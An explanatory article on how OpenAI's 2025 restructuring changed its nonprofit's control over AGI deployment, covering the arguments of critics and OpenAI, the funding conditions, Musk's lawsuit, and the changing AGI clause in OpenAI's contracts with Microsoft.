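# Should OpenAI's nonprofit keep control over whether and how AGI is deployed?

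## What the nonprofit controlled before and after the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI is the San Francisco organization that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a charity to develop advanced artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity rather than investors. A for-profit company under the charity now does the research and sells the products. Until October 2025, OpenAI said that if the company built artificial general intelligence (AGI), the charity would decide whether to release it, to whom and on what terms. Since the restructuring that month, who decides depends on the reason for the decision.

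OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, whoever builds it. The nonprofit is OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware charity that was renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group PBC the same month. A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

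A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose, so American law gives that job to state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California therefore both had a say in what OpenAI could do with its nonprofit.

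### The 2019 structure and the promise about AGI

OpenAI created its for-profit company in March 2019, after concluding that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). The company was a partnership in which the nonprofit ran the business as general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. The limited partners signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

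The company also capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could receive at most a little over $10 billion in total. OpenAI expected AGI to be worth far more than the company would owe investors and staff, which would have left most of the gain with the nonprofit.

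Altman listed these safeguards for the US Senate in May 2023 and added one about AGI itself: "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." The nonprofit might then have subsidized access to AGI or handed control of it to a governmental body, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from a coalition of former OpenAI employees, legal experts and nonprofit groups. Since the nonprofit already ran the whole company, the reservation probably mattered most as a limit on what outsiders could claim. Microsoft, the largest outsider, had no contractual right to AGI technology.

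### How the plan to end nonprofit control failed

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) proposed to separate the nonprofit from the company. It argued that investors at the scale it now needed wanted conventional shares, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the work. The company would become a PBC and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent advisers, hire its own staff, and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The announcement named the mission as the PBC's public purpose, contrary to critics' later claim that OpenAI had not committed to this. But in an ordinary PBC the mission would have been one consideration to balance against shareholders' returns.

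Jennings had opened a review on October 9, 2024, when news of the plan came out, and her office hired outside counsel and the financial adviser Moelis & Company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she aimed to keep the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, maintain the nonprofit's control, and get the nonprofit fair treatment, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. Bonta's office investigated for about a year and a half. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he wanted to ensure that charitable assets were used for their intended purpose, that safety had priority, and that OpenAI stayed in California. Neither list of aims includes the nonprofit's right to govern AGI.

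In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta, and Not For Private Gain asked both attorneys general to stop the plan. On May 5 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. Ten days later OpenAI still said in a letter to Bonta that the April petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

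The May announcement dropped the profit caps, which Altman thought had made sense when a single AGI project might dominate but no longer did with many competitors. It did not define the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain objected that the company's directors would still have no enforceable duty to put the mission first, and cited press reports that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss them. The final terms, which the attorneys general negotiated over the following months, partly address both points. California's memorandum of understanding is dated October 27, 2025. Delaware issued its statement of no objection on October 28, and the restructuring closed the same day.

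| | 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the company | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board, with the nonprofit as a shareholder | The company's own board, which the nonprofit appoints; a nonprofit committee must approve safety and security actions |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit, by express reservation | The company, by default | The company, subject to the committee's safety powers |
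| What directors may weigh | The mission first, even if investors lose everything | The mission, balanced against shareholders' and other interests | Only the mission on safety and security; a balance on everything else |
| Profit caps | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Not mentioned; ordinary shares | None; ordinary shares |
| Attorney-general oversight | Over the nonprofit, and through it the whole business | Over the charity, with almost no reach into the company | Over the nonprofit's use of its powers, and over compliance with the agreements |

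The nonprofit did not regain the right to govern AGI. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI mentions AGI in a preamble about Californian talent, in a clause on what information a committee chair receives, and in a promise to reduce risks to teens and others. None of these passages gives the nonprofit more say over AGI than it has over any other product.

### The powers the nonprofit holds now

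The nonprofit holds a special class of stock, the Class N shares, which carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a non-exclusive power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites the company's certificate of incorporation, which also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's *Our structure*, on its website, mentions only that the nonprofit can replace directors at any time.

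How much the shareholders' power matters depends on who owns the ordinary shares. At closing, the nonprofit owned 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for it, so it would fail without Microsoft's support. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that a $122 billion fundraising round in March 2026 may have diluted the nonprofit's stake to about 22 percent, which would weaken this protection.

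The nonprofit's power to appoint the board does not depend on its ordinary shares. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell its whole stake and still choose the board. It would, however, lose its votes against removing directors. Only the nonprofit's board can decide whether to give up the Class N shares.

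On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. The memorandum expressly rules out "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". An ordinary PBC has no such rule. On other issues, the directors balance the mission against other interests, as they would in an ordinary PBC. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

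The **Safety and Security Committee** is a committee of the nonprofit's board, and its chair may not be a director of the company. It oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. A contract between the nonprofit and the company is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. The committee can also require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit release. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives everything the board receives, plus any further safety information that directors get. The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

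**Changes that need the nonprofit's consent.** While it holds the Class N shares, the nonprofit must approve in writing before the company can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article that states its mission;
- sell material assets of the business or enter what the certificate calls a deemed liquidation event;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other stock with a vote on directors, with an exception for some ordinary shares, such as those it issues in acquisitions;
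- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that falls disproportionately on the Class N holder.

These rights protect the nonprofit's position from erosion. They do not extend to prices, customers, licensing or the timing of a product launch.

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. An incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts for the review at the nonprofit's expense but has no veto under the clause, and would have to go to court to block a change. The memorandum names the Superior Court in San Francisco for disputes.

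The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The California memorandum, the Delaware statement and the company's certificate of incorporation are public. Several documents that determine how far these powers extend are not, including the contract that creates the approval right, the agreement on staff and resources, and the written consent of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. OpenAI has also not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue, though both the mission-only rule and the approval right depend on that phrase. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the contractual language and to confirm that the nonprofit's powers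 would survive the company's planned stock market listing.

### If the committee judges a model dangerous

Suppose the company finishes a model that scores below every threshold in its safety policy, but the committee concludes that the tests missed a serious danger, such as the model's ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon.

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board could have refused to release an AGI model. The board ran the company, its duty was to the mission, and investors had agreed in writing that they might lose their money. If the directors had released the model for revenue, an attorney general could have acted against them.

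The December 2024 proposal would have let the company's board decide whether and how to deploy AGI, and the board would have had to balance the danger against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit could have objected as a shareholder but done little else. OpenAI's announcement gave it no role in safety. If the company had ignored its public purpose, only shareholders would have had standing to sue.

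Today the committee can halt the release, and it has delayed models before. The company's directors cannot object that a delay costs shareholders too much, because the mission-only rule forbids them to consider that cost. An attorney general could also step in if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. For this kind of decision, the arrangement comes close to the control the nonprofit had before. But the old board managed the company and could have redirected its research or budget, whereas the committee approves, blocks or attaches conditions to what the company brings to it.

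### If the model is safe but selling it would concentrate wealth or power

Suppose the company has a system that meets the Charter's definition of AGI. It passes every test, and the committee finds nothing wrong with it. The company plans to sell it at a very high price to a handful of corporations, which would use it to drive their competitors out of business. Nobody is misusing the system, and it does exactly what its makers intended.

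Before October 2025, the nonprofit had the power to decide whether and how AGI would be deployed. It could have refused to sell the system, offered it to everyone at a low price or given it to a public body. Whatever it chose, the profit caps would have sent the largest gains to the nonprofit. Under the December 2024 proposal, the company would have made the decision, and the nonprofit would have received its share of the proceeds, which it could have spent on hospitals and schools.

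The first difficulty under the present arrangement is deciding whether the sale is a safety and security issue. A committee could argue that extreme concentration of power is a security threat, and might try to block the release on that basis. But the memorandum describes the committee's work as overseeing safety and security "processes and practices", which sounds more like testing and protecting models than choosing customers, and the contract that might settle the point is unpublished. If the sale is not a safety and security issue, neither the approval right nor the mission-only rule applies, and the company's directors may weigh the harm to the public against the money.

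The nonprofit's other rights add little to its control over deployment. Selling the AGI system outright could count as a sale of material assets and require the nonprofit's consent, but selling access to it, as the company does with its current models, probably would not. The nonprofit could use the system in its own charitable programs without paying, but could not keep it from paying customers. The company must publish the Charter, which lists broadly distributed benefits among its principles, as the guide to how it pursues the mission, but the Charter is not part of the certificate of incorporation that binds the directors.

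The nonprofit's remaining power is over who sits on the company's board. It could replace directors who favored the sale with others who opposed it, and Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could intervene if it kept directors who were undermining the mission. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to be willing to replace their colleagues or themselves. The new directors could reject the sale, but the agreements would not require them to. If holders of two-thirds of the shares voted against the new directors, shareholders could begin removing them, up to a third of the board each year.

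## The arguments over leaving AGI in the nonprofit's hands

Most of the arguments about who should govern AGI at OpenAI were made between December 2024, when the company proposed ending nonprofit control, and October 2025, when it completed its restructuring. Many were for or against a plan that OpenAI later changed, so some apply only partly to the present arrangement.

### Keeping AGI under the charity's control

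Not For Private Gain made the fullest case for nonprofit control in its letter of April 2025. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and ten former OpenAI employees. Their argument has four steps:

1. The charity exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way of pursuing that purpose.
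2. Control over how AGI is developed and used is the charity's means of achieving the purpose, because nobody is better placed to make AGI safe and widely beneficial than the organization that builds it.
3. No amount of money could buy an equivalent means.
4. A nonprofit that gives up control therefore defeats its own purpose, whatever price it gets, and its directors have no legal power to do that.

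The signatories based the first step of their argument on the nonprofit's articles of incorporation and on statements by OpenAI's leaders. Greg Brockman, now its president, said in 2019, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Under the Charter, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else build safe and beneficial AGI.

To support the second point, they quoted Altman, who said in 2020 that a successful AGI developer might capture all the future value in the universe, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". On that view, AGI is unlike the company's other products, and an arrangement that works well enough for selling chatbots might be a bad one for AGI.

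To support the third step, the signatories imagined a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The money might have done a lot of good, but it would not have served that nonprofit's purpose. The signatories added that the December 2024 plan put no price on control, and that the nonprofit would only have swapped its existing economic interest for shares.

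OpenAI's best reply is to the second step. Control of an AI developer is worth little if the developer falls behind, and the Charter states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its outside lawyers told Bonta that unless OpenAI raised more capital, a few companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

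Not For Private Gain had anticipated this reply, which assumes that humanity is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before its competitors. The signatories doubted that, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and broken a promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to the team responsible for AGI safety. They argued that OpenAI's legal duty to the public set it apart from its competitors, and that the plan would have removed that duty. If the worry was China, they added, OpenAI could offer its staff, technology and computing power to another American developer or to the US government.

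This rejoinder is strong against the December 2024 plan but weaker against the final terms, which keep the mission first in decisions about safety and security. It also depends on there being another project that deserves OpenAI's help. The signatories did not name one, but they asked the attorneys general to find out whether OpenAI thought any existed.

Twelve former employees made a similar argument in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The law professor Lawrence Lessig filed their brief on April 11, 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). They argued that a nonprofit that agreed to lose its controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted by NBC San Diego). OpenAI was telling the court that its structure made it hard to attract staff, while the former employees described nonprofit control as critical to attracting and keeping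 them. Both claims could be true of different people or different years. The judge rejected the brief on the ground that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

The judge did accept an earlier brief on whether the court should block the conversion, from Encode, an AI safety advocacy group whose staff signed the April letter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would make it easier for the business to turn into a "normal company". He also thought the mission had to govern both safety and product decisions, including pricing, which the nonprofit no longer controls.

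The AGI right itself mattered less to these critics than the April letter suggests. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain wrote that giving up the right, along with the profit caps, could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. But the group set both issues aside to concentrate on an enforceable duty to put the mission first, which it thought more basic than the power to choose directors. If the law requires directors to balance the mission against profit, replacements chosen by the nonprofit will face the same requirement and may reach the same decision.

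By November, Not For Private Gain was calling the end of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI "a poignant loss", though it conceded that the right might be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing. It judged the restructuring contrary to the mission but much better than the original plan. So the people who had argued hardest for the right did not treat its loss as decisive once the nonprofit had a veto on safety.

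### Whether the mission needs the capital

OpenAI's leaders argue that the mission requires OpenAI to build AGI and make it available to as many people as possible. They say this costs more than any charity can raise, and that investors will supply the money only on familiar terms. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. By May 2025 Altman was writing that it would need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to serve everyone who wanted to use its systems. OpenAI's lawyers also cited competitors' spending plans for 2025, which were up to $65 billion at Meta and $75 billion at Google.

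Altman also made a non-financial argument about who should hold AGI. In a letter to employees that OpenAI published, he recalled that many people around the organization in its early days thought AI should be "in the hands of a few trusted people". He had come to prefer giving everyone very capable tools with few restrictions, trusting that the good uses would far outweigh the bad.

The objection to letting a small, unelected charity board ration AGI is serious, but it does not show that the company's board should decide instead, since that board is also small and unelected. A nonprofit that governed AGI could have chosen wide access and made the company provide it. Wide access is currently the company's policy, and the company can change it.

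The claim about capital is easier to test, because some of the funding terms are public. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years. OpenAI's lawyers later told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the company's structure, and that the money OpenAI did secure depended on changing that structure.

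The next round was much larger. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a deal, signed on March 31, 2025, for up to $40 billion from the Japanese investment group and its partners. The first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI recapitalized its "economic waterfall" by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early 2026, and $10 billion otherwise. A waterfall sets who gets paid first and how much, and OpenAI's included the profit caps. So $20 billion, half of the total, depended on changing how the company divided its profits.

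SoftBank's announcement sets no condition about who controls OpenAI or who governs AGI. Five weeks after signing, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. SoftBank still paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December 2025, bringing its stake to about 11 percent, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). In February 2026 it committed another $30 billion to OpenAI, whose directors the nonprofit appoints. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) reports that it paid the first $10 billion on April 1.

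The funding record therefore supports OpenAI's case for ordinary shares and for removing the caps, but it counts against the December 2024 claim that raising the money also required ending nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain had already questioned that link in April 2025, noting that OpenAI had never explained why simpler shares required a weaker nonprofit. The old board could consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission, but not favor them at the mission's expense.

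The AGI right is a harder case. None of the published terms mentions it, but Fortune (2024) reported that under the old arrangements investors would get none of the financial benefits of AGI. Investors in a company that says it is about to build AGI would surely want to know whether their stake included its most valuable product. Keeping the right would probably have reduced the capital OpenAI could raise, but the amount is unknown and OpenAI has not published an estimate.

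When the restructuring closed, board chair Bret Taylor argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that it was good for the nonprofit too, because the charity would stay in control, become one of the best-resourced philanthropies ever, and grow richer as the company succeeded. He announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks, and said the new structure had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

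The link Taylor described between the company's success and the charity's wealth can also work against the mission. The nonprofit received a warrant, a right to extra shares, that takes effect only if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain objected that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better, and that the incentive could affect the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models.

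### Giving the assets to an independent charity

Some critics think the nonprofit's board will not use its power against the company, however much power it has. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, wants an independent charity to hold the assets. Its main argument appears in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which was filed in April and which OpenAI's lawyers answered. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had complete legal control of OpenAI and used it to dismiss Altman as chief executive. People with a financial interest in the company got him reinstated within days, and directors who had voted to remove him had to resign. The petitioners concluded that a board that could not enforce that decision could not protect charitable assets.

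They had in mind a precedent from the 1990s, when California regulators made nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit companies fund independent foundations. Blue Cross of California gave more than $3 billion in stock to two of them, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

OpenAI's lawyers rejected both the petitioners' account of Altman's return and their use of the health cases as precedent. They said Altman returned because virtually all of the staff supported him, called it outrageous to suggest that employees were protecting their shares, and said the nonprofit came out of the episode stronger, with five new independent directors within months. They argued that the health cases relied on a statute about health facilities, and that there was nothing to value or transfer because OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting to anything or giving up control.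 They also accused the petitioners of inventing a plan to remove nonprofit control. That was unfair, since the petition described the plan OpenAI had announced in December and did not drop until four weeks after the petition was filed.

The legal reply may well be right, but it doesn't address the worry about independence. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told reporters in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. He said nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its values, and he compared it to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests. He overstates the record, since the board dismissed Altman in 2023, though only for days, and its safety committee has delayed models.

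A transfer would not necessarily help with AGI. An independent charity that received only ordinary shares would have plenty of money but little say over the company, an outcome Not For Private Gain compared to selling the Manhattan Project. To govern anything, the new charity would also need the Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint directors. The petition predates those shares and calls for the transfer of "charitable assets" in general. If the aim is a board willing to overrule the company, a smaller change would be to keep the nonprofit and replace the directors who sit on both boards. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, was closer to this position when he told CalMatters that the safety committee needed more independence.

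The coalition's recent requests are more modest than the transfer. In May 2026, citing evidence from Musk's trial, it asked Bonta to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI's planned listing, and to review whether the nonprofit's governance protects it from conflicts of interest. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) estimates that those assets are worth at least $180 billion and still describes independent control as the goal. Russell reported in the *Sacramento Bee* that the coalition has also asked Bonta to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, which the coalition regards as self-dealing by senior leaders.

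### Objections from rivals

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years on the understanding that it was a charity, and argued in his lawsuit that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a source of private wealth. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

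Musk is also a competitor. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes rival models and had raised more than $12 billion by May 2025. OpenAI says Musk agreed in 2017 that it would need a for-profit structure, and that negotiations failed because he wanted full control. When Musk asked California's attorney general to join the suit, the office declined because it did not see how the suit served the state's public interest, Tong reported for Reuters in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

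All this is a reason to doubt Musk's motives, and perhaps his memory of early conversations. But it has little bearing on whether a charity may give up control of AGI, and people with no stake in xAI made much the same argument as Musk. The remedies he sought are mixed evidence of his motives. He asked for $150 billion to go to charity and not to himself, but he also asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, which would have badly hurt a competitor.

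In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham meant to disrupt fundraising, and Musk's own lawyers said he would withdraw it if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan. Sincere or not, the bid drew attention to how much the nonprofit would receive. At the time, it was reportedly going to get a stake worth about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company depending on the valuation. It ended up with 26 percent, though it is unclear whether the bid had anything to do with the increase. A higher offer would not satisfy those who think no price can replace control.

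Meta, another competitor, wrote to Bonta in December 2024 asking him to stop the conversion. It argued that if OpenAI succeeded, other startups could begin as charities, collect the tax advantages, and become ordinary companies once they could make a profit. Meta would have gained from any delay at OpenAI. But a few months later the San Francisco Foundation's petition, whose signatories were not selling AI models, gave a similar warning about precedent.

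Musk's claims went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft. The jury stopped at the first question on its form, so neither it nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust. Molo said he planned to appeal. In *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because timeliness was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

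### Two disputed facts

The sides disagree partly about values, such as how far to trust the public with powerful tools, and partly about two factual questions.

One difficulty is deciding who determines that AGI exists. While the nonprofit managed the whole company, the answer mattered mainly to outsiders such as Microsoft. If the nonprofit no longer manages the company but keeps a separate right to govern AGI, someone must declare that AGI has arrived. A company that stood to lose its best product at that point would have a strong reason to delay the declaration. There may also be no obvious day for the right to begin if progress is gradual, and OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that it had come to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". Dorff and Whitmer (2025), who both signed the Not For Private Gain letters, themselves called AGI "a contested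 concept" in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*.

People also disagree about whether the nonprofit's control is real. OpenAI's case for the restructuring depends on it, since Altman and Taylor both defended the new structure by saying that the nonprofit remains in charge. Weissman and EyesOnOpenAI think the control is not real. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain took a position somewhere in between. It valued the nonprofit's new powers, but noted that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. If those directors were loyal mainly to the company, it wrote, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless".

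## Who decides that AGI has been reached: the clause with Microsoft

Long before the restructuring, OpenAI had to settle who decides whether AGI has been reached, because from 2019 Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on that decision. The two companies have since changed the test for AGI, who decides whether it has been met, and what happens if it has. They may have dropped the clause altogether.

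### The board's decision and the $100 billion test

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the clause through OpenAI's public posts. In the first, from July 2019, OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing $1 billion. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Its definition of AGI, as quoted in Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), matches the Charter's almost word for word.

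The nonprofit's board had the final say on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft's license and other commercial terms did not cover AGI, as OpenAI explained in a passage from its website quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*.

The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The executives also expected to make their money from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In an email that GeekWire found among the court filings, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed any return on the investment itself.

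The definition left a lot to the board's judgment. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that it is hard to put an economic value on many jobs, and that it may be impossible to tell whether a system meets the definition before people put it to work.

In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial test. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

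The $100 billion figure makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. Under the test, Microsoft kept its license until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay early investors up to their profit caps. Microsoft would probably have received most of the $100 billion. GeekWire reported from the trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

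The test also narrowed the board's discretion. The systems needed only the ability to generate the profits, so the board could have relied on a forecast, but OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Microsoft would still have had a license to an extremely capable, or extremely dangerous, system if that system was not expected to generate enough profit.

### Microsoft's fear of an early declaration

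By 2025 Microsoft had built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, later testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he had wanted to ensure access to the intellectual property. In a 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to Microsoft's early partnership with IBM on personal computers, from which Microsoft emerged the stronger company.

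According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Futurism, drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, described Nadella as skeptical that anyone could reach AGI. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, based on one high-performing model.

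Nadella had already objected in public to companies declaring AGI for themselves, calling it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" on a podcast in February 2025 (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*). He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent. He may well believe this, but it also suited Microsoft, since such a demanding test would have kept its license safe for years.

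Microsoft was in a strong bargaining position. Under the 2019 agreement, changes to OpenAI's structure needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that this requirement covered turning OpenAI into a PBC. OpenAI also had to meet SoftBank's year-end deadline. Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on September 11, and the final agreement followed on October 28.

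### The expert panel

Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published that day, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Three of Microsoft's benefits still depended on AGI:

- Its license was exclusive, and Azure was the only cloud service that could offer OpenAI's models to software developers, until AGI.
- OpenAI paid it a share of revenue, which Reuters puts at about 20 percent, until the panel verified AGI.
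- It had rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's most valuable right, its license to OpenAI's models and products, no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached. The license now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), which reported Nadella's testimony, noted that this was new.

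Under OpenAI's terms, the panel could only check a declaration that AGI had been reached, although GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself. The panel could therefore stop a premature declaration, which was Microsoft's worry, but could not prevent a late one. OpenAI did not specify whether the nonprofit's board or the company's would make the declaration.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been reached were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They did not publish the definition, so readers cannot tell from the statement whether the $100 billion test still applied.

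Reuters, citing The Information, reports that a large investment from Amazon could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. Altman told CNBC that because AGI was a "near-term thing", OpenAI was not making new deals that stop when it arrives. The two accounts are compatible, since AGI would trigger Amazon's investment rather than end the deal.

### What the April 2026 amendment changed

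The companies amended their agreement again on April 27, 2026. According to OpenAI's summary (2026), Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. GeekWire reported that The Information put the cap at $38 billion.

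OpenAI's summary does not mention AGI, the expert panel or research methods. Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause had ended, but only Willison qualified the inference, with "as far as I can tell".

They are clearly right about the revenue share and the exclusive rights. The payments no longer depend on AGI, and the exclusivity that AGI would have ended is already over. It is less certain that they are right about research methods. The April agreement amended the October one, so a term that the companies left alone would still apply. Microsoft's rights to research may therefore still end if the panel verifies AGI, which would leave the panel a small role. The companies may equally have removed the term without announcing it.

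### One declaration at three dates

If OpenAI declares that its newest model is AGI, and the declaration passes whatever check the contract requires, what Microsoft would lose depends on when this happens.

| | Mid-2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The nonprofit's board, reportedly bound by the $100 billion test | OpenAI, then the expert panel | Nobody, except perhaps the panel on research methods |
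| License to the AGI model | None | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
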